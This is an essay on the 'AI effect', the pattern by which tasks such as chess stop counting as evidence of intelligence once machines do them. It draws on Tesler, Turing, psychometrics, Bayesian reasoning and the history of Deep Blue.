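# The proxy cycle in AI progress: how the line of what machines cannot do keeps moving, and why nothing tells it to stop

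## What the pattern is and what it has been called

Arguments about whether machines are intelligent tend to follow a pattern. Someone picks a task, such as playing chess or holding a conversation, as the mark of real intelligence. Eventually a machine does it. Many people then decide that the task never needed much intelligence, and the argument moves on to a different one.

Arithmetic was an early example. Numerical calculation had a prominent place in the Primary Mental Abilities tests, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1938. Calculating machines then became common. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) claims only that they contributed to a downgrading of calculation in intelligence tests, and its source, the psychologist Robert Sternberg, was citing an earlier author. People still valued correct sums. The paper's explanation is that modern usage keeps the word "intelligence"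 for what is both good and rare, and a skill that anyone can get from a machine is no longer rare. By 1949, people arguing about whether a machine could think were discussing chess and sonnets.

### The four steps

A proxy is a task that people can test and that they take to indicate something they cannot test directly, which here is intelligence. Chess is the standard example. As Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog essay from about 2023, tells it, people in the early days of computing wanted to know whether a computer could reason like a human being. They had no good way to measure that, but they could easily measure how well something played chess. The proxy cycle is what happens to such tasks over time:

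1. Someone names a proxy, usually a task that nobody can see how to do without intelligence.
2. A machine meets it.
3. People discount the result, meaning that they lower its weight as evidence of intelligence after it is in.
4. Someone names another proxy, and the sequence starts again.

The Second Thoughts essay has its own four-step version, the "Great Cycle of AI Milestones", in which the third step gives a specific cause for the discounting. Once people understand how the program works, it stops seeming mysterious, and they conclude that the problem can't have required intelligence. That may well be the most common cause, but it fits a chess program better than a large language model (a system trained to predict text). A search through chess moves can be written out step by step, but nobody can do the same for how a language model arrives at an answer. It therefore seems better to define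 the pattern by its sequence of events alone, which looks the same whether people discount a result for good reasons or bad ones.

It also helps to separate the second step from the third, because most of the disagreement is about the third. In 2023 a research team claimed to have seen "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability) in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the two sides largely agreed about what the model had done. They disagreed about whether it counted as a sign of AGI, so more demonstrations of the same sort would not have done much to settle the dispute.

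Discounting a result is scientific correction when people would have accepted the reason for it whatever the result had been, for instance that the machine had seen the answers beforehand. It is denial when it protects a conclusion that no result could count against. Some apparent denial is only lag, the time it takes people who are open to the evidence to accept a sound result.

The cycle has no stopping rule, meaning a statement, fixed in advance, of which result would end the inquiry and what the verdict would be. A commercial contract shows how hard it is to write one, even when a lot of money depends on it. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement, some terms of which depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reported the following month that an expert panel must now verify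 any such declaration by OpenAI. This settles who decides, but not what evidence the experts would need. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but a panel could argue at length about what counts as "most".

### The names

"Proxy cycle" is a descriptive label, not a standard term. The usual names in the literature are the "AI effect" and "moving the goalposts", and the line most often quoted is from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter published it in 1979, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, as "Tesler's Theorem": AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

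Tesler remembered the remark differently. In *CV*, the page of his website that lists his adages and coinages, he dated it to about 1970 and wrote that what he "actually said" was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine can do must be something other than intelligence. He added that they apply the same reasoning to animals.

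The two wordings make different claims. The popular one is about AI, which is a research field, and a field can be "whatever hasn't been done yet" simply because researchers work on unsolved problems. Elaine Rich defined AI in this way, as the study of how to make computers do things at which people are better "at the moment". *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) quotes her definition in order to criticise it. Under that definition, a task leaves the field once machines do it better than people, which is tolerable as a description of what researchers work on. Tesler's own wording is about intelligence itself, so anyone who used it as a definition would rule out intelligent machines in advance.

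Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field called *Machines Who Think*, noted that once a machine solves a problem, people stop regarding the solution as evidence of intelligence. She used the phrase "odd paradox" for a separate observation, that other domains absorb the AI programs that work and AI researchers keep only the problems they haven't solved. The technology blog Daring Fireball (2016) printed a similar remark under the heading "The AI Effect", without naming an author. In that remark, critics respond to every success at checkers or at simple informal problems with "That's not thinking".

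The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in *Wired* in 2002 that as soon as researchers understand how a piece of intelligence works, people dismiss it as mere computation. Kevin Kelly wrote in the same magazine in 2014 that "every success in AI redefines it." He said people would once have claimed that only a superintelligent AI could drive a car or win at chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

"Moving the goalposts" is the harshest of these names. It means changing the terms of a contest after the other side has met them, so anyone who uses it is accusing someone of cheating and assuming that the original terms were right. People generally use it against sceptics, but the builders of AI systems change their targets too. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes "shifting definitional goalposts", and its clearest sign of the shift is that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, increasingly names superintelligence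 as the goal, where he used to name AGI.

### Two things called the AI effect

Some authors give "AI effect" a precise meaning. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, defines it as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to decide that it does not once a machine succeeds. He calls it the dual of the ELIZA effect, the readiness of many people to see intelligence in the behaviour of a simple program such as ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot.

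Other writers use the phrase for a change in what people call a product. *Always one step ahead*, from the technical publisher Packt, gives the example of A* search, a pathfinding method that many games use to move characters. It was a novel AI technique in the 1960s and is now a common graph algorithm. On this account, people call a program AI before its release and "just engineering" or "just software" afterwards. The passage quotes Tesler's sentence in his preferred form, which is about intelligence, but then explains it with "in other words" as a point about software labels, which shows how easily the two ideas are confused.

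But people can stop calling a program AI without changing their minds about what takes intelligence. A programmer who calls A* an ordinary algorithm may never have thought that path-finding took intelligence. Companies that avoided the words "artificial intelligence" when the field was out of favour now use them widely, and people have kept reclassifying skills anyway. Scientific American observed that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, a feat that would have astonished people thirty years earlier, it barely made the news. Only the reclassifying of skills belongs to the proxy cycle. What companies and programmers call their software depends on marketing and professional habit, so it is a poor guide to what anyone takes to be evidence of a mind.

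Nor does the name settle whether the people who reclassify a skill are making a mistake. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, uses "AI effect" with hardly any note of complaint. Researchers, he says, mostly build machines for tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them. The machines then do the tasks without being intelligent, and this is part of why they work so well: a system designed for one function is more predictable than a person. On that view, to drop a task from the list once a machine has done it "without full-fledged intelligence" is to report a finding. (He adds that it would be unfair to deny all intelligent behaviour to current systems, particularly those that learn.)

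In *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, Bailey objects to the usual account. People believed that only a human-like intelligence could win at chess because they assumed that playing really well meant playing as humans do, with all the abilities humans bring to the game. Then a machine that could do nothing but play chess won. Bailey concludes that a task that seemed to need strong AI (a machine with intelligence at or above the human level) turned out to be possible with weak AI (a machine built for a narrow task). On this view, Tesler's slogan is misleading because "hasn't been done yet" suggests that only time separates today's programs from strong AI.

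This seems right about chess, but the same argument works equally well after any success. If a task is classed as weak AI whenever a machine does it, then "weak AI" is just a list of what machines have done, and Bailey's distinction turns back into the slogan it was meant to replace. To avoid that, one would have to say beforehand what would count as a success for strong AI.

### Turing's "various disabilities"

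The worry predates all of its names. Turing (1950), which proposed the imitation game (a test by typed conversation), answers nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. The fifth is a group he called "Arguments from Various Disabilities", in which the speaker grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but adds that "you will never be able to make one to do X". The examples of X he collected included kindness, a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

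This is the proxy cycle in miniature because the opening concession covers whatever machines have already done. When machines succeed at something new, the speaker can just add it to the concession and choose another X.

Turing noticed that people usually gave no support for these claims, and he thought they rested on scientific induction, mostly unconscious. A man has seen thousands of machines. They were ugly, each served a very limited purpose and was useless for even a slightly different one, and none behaved in more than a few ways. He concludes that machines must be like this. But his sample is unrepresentative, because many of those limits came from very small storage capacity. Until shortly before Turing wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare. In his view, people who complained that machines could behave in only a few ways were really complaining about how little machines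 could store. He compared this use of induction to that of English children, most of whom decide from what they have heard so far that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

Turing also responded individually to some of the claims about what machines could not do. One was that a machine would give itself away in the imitation game by never making an arithmetic mistake. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. Another was that no machine could enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought it might be possible to build one that did, but that it would be idiotic to try.

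Turing's reply removes a bad reason for saying that a machine will "never" do X, but it gives no reason to expect that a machine will do any particular X. Elsewhere in the paper, he admits to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and says that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

Turing also saw that the experiment might not persuade everyone. He wrote that describing how a machine could do one of the X's doesn't make much of an impression, because even before a machine has done it, people think the method, which must be mechanical, is "really rather base". Gonçalves finds the same thought in a report Turing wrote in 1948, which holds that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Two people can disagree about the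 same machine because one of them has worked out the rules of its behaviour. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people as judges in his game, since he expected experts to explain the intelligence away.

On Gonçalves's account, Turing was content with chess as a first testbed until the middle of 1949. His critics, including the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, dismissed chess as unimpressive because it was bound by rules, and demanded mastery of human language instead. No machine yet played chess well, so they were objecting to a proxy in advance, which is the best time to object, rather than moving the goalposts to discount a result.

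*No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in The American Scholar by a critic of a later generation, starts from Ada Lovelace's remark of 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The critic takes this to mean that computers can do everything people know how to instruct them to do, and only that. He says this explains why computers keep performing feats that look like thinking while critics like him keep insisting that they do not think. His position is consistent, and he states it openly. But it fits every feat a computer could perform under instruction, so to learn whether it is more than a fixed conclusion, one would have to ask him what result would count against it.

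## Why a task that marks intelligence in people may not mark it in machines

Anyone who names a proxy for machine intelligence relies on an inference that people seldom spell out:

1. In people, doing X well goes with general ability.
2. This machine does X well.
3. So this machine probably has general ability.

A machine can do a task perfectly and still lack the general ability that the task indicates in people. The evidence linking the task to general ability comes from people, so applying it to a machine assumes that whatever connects the two in people also connects them in the machine. When a machine succeeds, people tend to argue about whether it really did the task or had some kind of help, but settling that would not show that the assumption holds.

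### A correlation among people

The claim about people is well supported. When psychologists give many people many different mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call the common factor behind the scores *g*. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares *g* to physical fitness. If a group of people ran, swam, did sit-ups and threw basketballs, their results would correlate too. A car would beat all of them over 100 metres, but its speed would not be evidence that it could swim.

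Chollet also explains why a skill such as chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using an ability that could also have been used to learn many other things. A machine may have acquired the same skill another way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a similar point about IQ tests, on which language models already score above the human average. At best, they say, the puzzle-solving in these tests correlates with a broader capacity "in one species".

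Psychologists have a precise way of stating what the inference needs. A standard model of a test treats the score on each question as

X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the test-taker's true level of the trait, λ is how strongly the trait shows up in answers to that question, α is a baseline and ε is noise. Test designers estimate α and λ from a sample of people. The test has *measurement invariance* for some other group if

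F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

which means that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chances of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that nobody can read a machine's score as a human score without checking this first. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may well show a number, but if it showed zero, nobody would think the robot had died. By the same reasoning, a lack of invariance wouldn't show that the machine lacks the trait, only that this test can't tell us.

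*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) provides some evidence that the problem is real. It reports on tests of sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. Most of the models answered about as consistently as people do, and their scores on related tests lined up roughly as theory predicts. But the scores poorly predicted how the models behaved in other tasks. For sexism and racism the correlation was negative, so models that behaved with more prejudice tended to get lower prejudice scores. These tests measure attitudes, so the result may not carry over to tests of ability.

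A study of simple grid puzzles comes closer to ability. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which writes up a lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, describes how researchers asked people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, to solve each puzzle and state the rule behind it. When people got the answer right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. For the models it was about 70%. A right answer from one of these models was therefore weaker evidence that it had found the intended idea, although still quite good evidence. (The rule that a model states may also differ from whatever it used to get the answer.)

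### How a machine can have the skill without the ability

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and what it experiences. Skill is only the product of that process, and he says developers can "buy" it in two ways. The first is to build in knowledge. An engineer who works out how to solve a certain kind of IQ-test question can write the solution into a program, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. The second is to supply enormous amounts of data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that finds the stored situation most similar to each new one and copies its response. With unlimited examples, the table could master any video game but would have almost no ability to deal with situations unlike those examples.

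Chollet concludes that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task itself tests the ability to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks. This follows from his definition of intelligence, which not everyone shares. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarised some 70 definitions as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that definition, a machine with enough skills might count as intelligent regardless of how it acquired them. But even someone who prefers that definition should accept a weaker version of Chollet's claim, that skill at a single task is less evidence of intelligence if the developers knew the task in advance.

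People are also bad at guessing which tasks need general ability. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. One is assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. We are mostly unaware of how much processing goes into seeing a room or walking down a crowded street, so we pick chess or mathematics as the test of a mind. Another is treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

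Her third fallacy concerns names. Researchers call a test "reading comprehension" because they hope it measures that, and when a machine beats the human score, journalists write headlines saying that computers read better than people. Those headlines assume that the test measures what its name describes. The fourth fallacy is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. Everyone who takes a human intelligence test also has a body and years of experience in the world, so the designers never had to check what those contribute. Mitchell's examples of what machines couldn't do are from 2021, but the fallacies don't depend on them.

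Sometimes nobody can see what is wrong with a proxy until a machine meets it. *The AI Progress Paradox*, another essay from the Second Thoughts blog, uses this to defend people who move the goalposts: "only by reaching the goal can we understand that the goal was incomplete". Its main comparison is with self-driving cars, which engineers had to teach to stay in lane before they could find out what else driving involves, such as not stopping in wet concrete, as one driverless car did. This defence is reasonable as long as people learn something about the task from the machine's solution. They should be able to say what the machine did and why that falls short of answering the original question, not just that a machine did it.

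Naming a proxy for intelligence can also make it less reliable. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". When people start treating X as the mark of intelligence, many more of them have a reason to build a machine that does X and nothing else. Chollet argues that once developers settle on an objective, they or the automatic training process will tend to take every available shortcut to it. He points to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, where the winning models are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest.

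Even a test that closely resembles real work can miss much of what it is meant to measure. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source software review 296 code changes that AI agents had written in response to real problem reports. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that real projects had already adopted. After adjusting for this strictness, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests still weren't good enough to accept. But the agents had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of doing better.

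### How much a pass should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much any of this matters. Let G be the hypothesis that a machine has general intelligence. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds of G after the result = odds of G before × P(result | G) / P(result | not G)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if G is true than if G is false. **All the probabilities below are made up for illustration**, and nobody has measured the real ones.

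Suppose G starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a machine with general intelligence would pass the test half the time, and one without it would pass once in a thousand tries. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.001 = 500, so a pass changes the odds to 500 to 99, a probability of about 83%. This is roughly the position of someone who can't imagine how a machine could do X without being intelligent.

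Now suppose the engineers explain how the machine works, and it turns out a narrow method also passes half the time. The ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so G stays at 1%. Our observer's estimate has fallen from 83% back to 1%, though the machine's performance hasn't changed. The revision is justified, even if it might look like moving the goalposts, because the figure of one in a thousand was a wrong guess about what narrow methods could do, made when nobody knew of a good one.

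Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. If narrow methods pass one time in twenty, the ratio is 10 and a pass raises the probability of G to about 9%. Goodhart's law also applies, because developers who work on a test directly raise the chance that a machine without general intelligence will pass it.

Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s, is the classic case of discounting a result for this reason. Hans tapped out answers to arithmetic problems, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans couldn't answer if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression. A horse that could read faces was about as likely to have given the earlier correct answers as a horse that could count.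 If Hans had still answered correctly in Pfungst's experiments, the case that he could count would have been much stronger.

Knowing *something* about the mechanism isn't enough, though. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) replies to Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who had argued from behavioural evidence that language models already have human-level intelligence. Vannacci answers that "the known generative mechanism itself" sufficiently explains what the models do, so establishing general intelligence would take behaviour that the mechanism could not fully account for.

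But an explanation only lowers the likelihood ratio if it makes a pass more probable for a machine *without* general intelligence. Pfungst's explanation did this for the horse, and it also predicted which questions Hans would get wrong. We can know that a language model generates text from learned probabilities without knowing which problems it will fail. Vannacci's condition, taken literally, also seems too strong, because a machine whose workings people fully understood could never meet it, however intelligent it was.

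### How much a failure should count

Passing a test is no evidence of general intelligence if machines with and without it pass equally often. But then they also fail equally often, so failing is no evidence against general intelligence. A critic who dismisses a test on these grounds after a machine passes it therefore can't cite earlier failures as evidence that machines lacked general intelligence.

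*AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) discusses a rule that breaks this constraint, under which success at a task never supports a cognitive ability and failure always counts against it. The rule violates what philosophers call the principle of reflection, which requires your current estimate to equal the average of the estimates you expect to hold after the test, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the first example above, a pass has about a 0.6% chance and would raise G to 83%, while a fail has a 99.4% chance and would lower it to 0.5%. The average is 1%, the same as the starting estimate. If a fail would lower your estimate and a pass couldn't raise it, you should lower it before running the test.

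Rushing doubts that critics mean anything so crude and considers a subtler rule, under which behaviour alone is no evidence of understanding but becomes evidence once we know whether the machine has some relevant inner feature. One candidate is "symbol grounding", a connection between words and the things they refer to. Suppose success makes real understanding more likely both in machines with grounding and in machines without it, and that grounding itself makes understanding more likely. Success could then make no difference overall only if it were more common among machines that lack grounding. Failing a language test would then be a sign that a machine's words are grounded, which is absurd. Critics can avoid this result by admitting that success is at least some evidence of understanding, and then arguing about how much.

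A position close to the one Rushing attacks is still sensible. Some tasks are nearly necessary for general intelligence but far from sufficient. Almost anything intelligent can do them, but so can many things that aren't. Suppose a machine passes such a test with probability 0.98 if it is generally intelligent and 0.49 if it is not. A pass doubles the odds that it is generally intelligent, while a fail multiplies them by 0.02/0.51, cutting them about 25-fold. It is then reasonable to be unimpressed by a pass and take a fail very seriously, as long as the pass still raises your estimate a little.

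| Chance of passing with G | Chance of passing without G | G after a pass | G after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 83% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.98 | 0.49 | 2% | 0.04% |

*(Illustrative numbers. G starts at 1% in every row.)*

The figure of 0.98 may itself be an assumption carried over from judging people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI is likely to be a "strange" intelligence, superhuman at some things and prone to silly mistakes at others. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as evidence that they lack general intelligence. If a generally intelligent machine would pass an apparently easy test only 60% of the time, a fail lowers the odds that a machine is generally intelligent by about a fifth, instead of cutting them 25-fold. So a sceptic who reads a lot into one absurd error makes the same mistake as an enthusiast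 who reads a lot into one IQ score, because both use probabilities based on people.

### Adding up the passes

Several results that each only double the odds of G can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose a machine passes ten tests of the nearly necessary kind. If the results are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether G is true, knowing one result doesn't help us predict the others, then the likelihood ratios multiply. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the probability of G from 1% to about 91%.

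Someone who hears about the results one at a time might say after each, correctly, that the test doesn't prove much, and go back to 1% before the next one. After ten passes they would still be at 1%. Their mistake would be to discard the little evidence each pass did provide. The proxy cycle makes this mistake easy because people treat each proxy as a separate episode that ends when they lose interest in it.

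Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* argues from the breadth of what today's frontier models can do. Early AI systems concentrated on single tasks, but frontier models have the "key property of generality", much as the ENIAC of 1945 was a general-purpose computer despite being far slower than later ones. Breadth is a better argument than one impressive score, because a narrow method that explains one success may not explain the rest.

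The obvious reply is that the passes aren't independent, so a long list of them may be one success counted many times. *The AI Progress Paradox* compares language models to a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments. We are impressed, but we don't ask whether the player will soon win the Tour de France. When the essay appeared, the tasks that models were mastering resembled one another. They needed no background on the situation, and a qualified person could do each part in a few minutes without going back to revise.

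The effect depends on how likely a shared shortcut is. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a machine without general intelligence has some trick that passes all ten tests. If it has no such trick, it passes each test independently about 43% of the time, which keeps its overall pass rate on each test at 0.49. The probability of ten passes is then about 0.82 with G and 0.10 without it. The likelihood ratio falls from 1,024 to about 8, and the probability of G after ten passes falls from 91% to roughly 8%. Even a fairly small chance of a shared shortcut therefore removes most of the weight of the evidence, and adding more tests that the same trick could pass wouldn't restore it.

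But 8% is still well above 1%, so the reply doesn't justify going back to the start after each result. It also implies that the next test should be a task the suspected trick could not do. *The AI Progress Paradox* suggests large, open-ended creative work. A critic who names such a task in advance has explained why the earlier passes should count for less and what result would make up for that. Objecting that "the results are all correlated" is much less useful if the critic won't say what they have in common.

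Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object to the whole exercise because it treats general intelligence as something a machine either has or lacks. They think it is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, with no natural way to weight different goals and environments. We can avoid this objection by replacing G with something more definite, such as the claim that a machine can do most of the tasks on a particular list. The arithmetic works just as well, but someone has to write the list, and people who write different lists will have the same kind of dispute as the one over "sparks" of AGI.

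## Chess, Go and later games

Chess is the best-documented case of the proxy cycle, because the people who chose it wrote down what they expected it to show. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, claimed that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. According to Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts, many young researchers shared this faith. These researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that they could isolate these principles in chess "as easily as anyplace else".

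It seems fair to complain that somebody should have noticed all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional, although Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought it was no use complaining decades later. People didn't need a computer to see that a person can be very good at chess without exceptional general ability.

The 1958 claim also seems to have assumed that a champion program would imitate human thought. Simon helped design a program that tried to emulate a grandmaster's thought processes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprinted 1996 New York Times report. A champion program of that kind would have taught researchers a lot about how people think, while one that won in some other way might teach them very little. Much of the later argument about chess was about this difference.

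### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

Early chess programs played badly enough to encourage critics of the young field of AI. The best known was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

That sentence describes the programs of 1965, but Dreyfus also made a forecast in the paper. He sorted intelligent activities into four types and argued that digital computers could be programmed to do only two of them. He put chess and Go in one of the other two, because no program could work through all the possible moves. Significant developments there, he wrote, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only known prototype was the human brain.

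In January 1967 Mac Hack VI, a chess program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship. It drew one game, lost four and received a beginner's rating, but it beat Dreyfus the same year.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, describes the episode with some glee in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He was hardly a neutral witness, since he had arranged the game himself and subtitled his memo "A Budget of Fallacies". He says a computing newsletter printed the moves with no comment except Dreyfus's own words about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

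Dreyfus was right about that sentence. In an oral history quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack*, Greenblatt remembered him as saying something like "computers will never be any good for chess", which is a much stronger claim. Mac Hack's win over Dreyfus wasn't much of a test of either claim, because both were weak players. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) points out that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur.

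Papert's more serious point was that Dreyfus's forecast created a problem for him whether or not he considered Greenblatt's program a "significant development." If he did not, because it hadn't won the world championship and didn't think like a person, then he was no longer attacking researchers who hoped only for ordinary human competence. If he did, his method had failed, because he had inferred from the difficulties of existing programs that a boundary was near, and a better program had arrived almost at once.

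Papert has the stronger argument in this exchange. "Significant" could mean whatever the next program had not done. Dreyfus could have avoided this problem by naming a level of play, such as master strength, that no digital computer would reach. People could then have tested his forecast, and it would have turned out to be false.

Dreyfus later defended a different claim, about people. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he says that beginners at chess follow rules but a grandmaster simply sees what to do, and that there is no reason to think the beginner's rules are still at work underneath. That may well be true, and a machine that wins by other means doesn't count against it. But a claim about how people play doesn't show that a machine must play as a grandmaster does.

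### How a chess program searches

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the basic two-part design of a chess program to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function generates the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. An evaluation function scores the position at the end of each sequence, for instance by counting the pieces each side has left. The program then works backwards from these scores, choosing the highest-scoring move on its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the lowest-scoring one. This procedure is called minimax.

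The difficulty is the number of possible move sequences. Papert gives 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position, compared with 7 in checkers. Looking six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, therefore means considering about 729 million sequences (30⁶) in chess but only about 118,000 (7⁶) in checkers. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, examined roughly 200 million positions a second. At that rate, looking six moves ahead in chess would take about four seconds, and looking twelve ahead would take about 84 years.

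Fortunately, a program can skip most of the sequences without any risk. Suppose it is choosing between moves A and B. It examines B and finds that the opponent's best reply leads to a level position, with a score of 0. Then it starts on A, and the first reply it tries costs it a bishop, for a score of −3. It can drop A immediately, because the opponent would never allow it anything better than −3. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same result as the full search. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, a search of twelve moves needs only about 2 × 30⁶ positions, and 84 years becomes about seven seconds. (Real programs don't order the moves perfectly, and they search some lines more deeply than others, so these figures are only a guide.)

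A deep search can produce moves that look planned, even though the procedure involves no plan. If taking a pawn now would lose a rook ten moves later, the program leaves the pawn alone, and a spectator might think it has good judgement. Frederick Friedel, who advised Garry Kasparov on computers, said in 1996 that in Deep Blue's play "mere tactics are translating into strategy", according to The Spokesman-Review.

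People learned more about chess than about machines from the eventual result. They already knew that computers could calculate quickly and were getting faster. The result showed most of them how much of a grandmaster's judgement fast calculation could replace.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter wrongly speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought that some programs might become that good, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. If asked to play, one of them might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

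In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov, the world champion, but Kasparov won the match. Before the rematch in May 1997, most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report written afterwards. He lost 3.5 to 2.5, his first defeat in a match. Chabris writes in *Brave New Chess World* that the machine's win in the second game shocked even its developers.

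Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened in his match against Deep Blue. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* traces his suspicion to an illogical move in the first game, which looked to him like something only a person would play. He found it even more alarming that the machine might have thought of the move alone. Years later Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained that the program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard had made it play one at random. A single striking move is poor evidence of intelligence, since even one of the strongest players in history mistook the result of a software fault for a sign of thought.

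### What people said about the win

After the 1996 match, in which Deep Blue won only one game, Hofstadter told the reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but you could bypass deep thinking in chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

This was discounting, and he had a good reason for it. In 1979 he had speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would also be generally intelligent. Deep Blue was well on its way to playing at that level and had no general intelligence, so it made sense to give up the belief that the two had to go together. He also said openly that he had been wrong.

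His next step is harder to defend. In the book he had treated chess as a creative endeavour like composing music or writing, but now he ranked it below them because it lacked their "deep emotional qualities". The difference may well be real, but it was just as visible in 1979, and he seems to have given it importance only after computers improved. To his credit, he named the next proxies clearly, saying he would feel it was "a terrible thing" if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level. He said this long before language models changed his mind.

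The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote about the same prediction between the two matches. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, agrees that Deep Blue had "thoroughly disproved" it, and adds a list of things the program could not do. It couldn't say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. These are good tests, because they ask about chess itself and anyone who understands the game can answer them. (Today's chatbots can explain checkmate without difficulty, though many of them play chess far worse than Deep Blue did.)

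But Davis also argues that in a deeper sense the match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right". Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding the program's weaknesses and exploiting them. Davis takes this power of abstraction to be what Hofstadter was really writing about. He says that even if a later program overcame this power within a chess match, "the essential point remains". This breaks the rule that evidence must be able to count both ways. If Kasparov's win in 1996 supported the claim about abstraction, his loss in 1997 should have counted at least a little against it.

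Drew McDermott, another computer scientist, told his students after the 1996 match that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits the mistake and agrees that Deep Blue isn't really intelligent, but rejects the reason most people gave, that it only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. He argues that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, so a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind from the inside.

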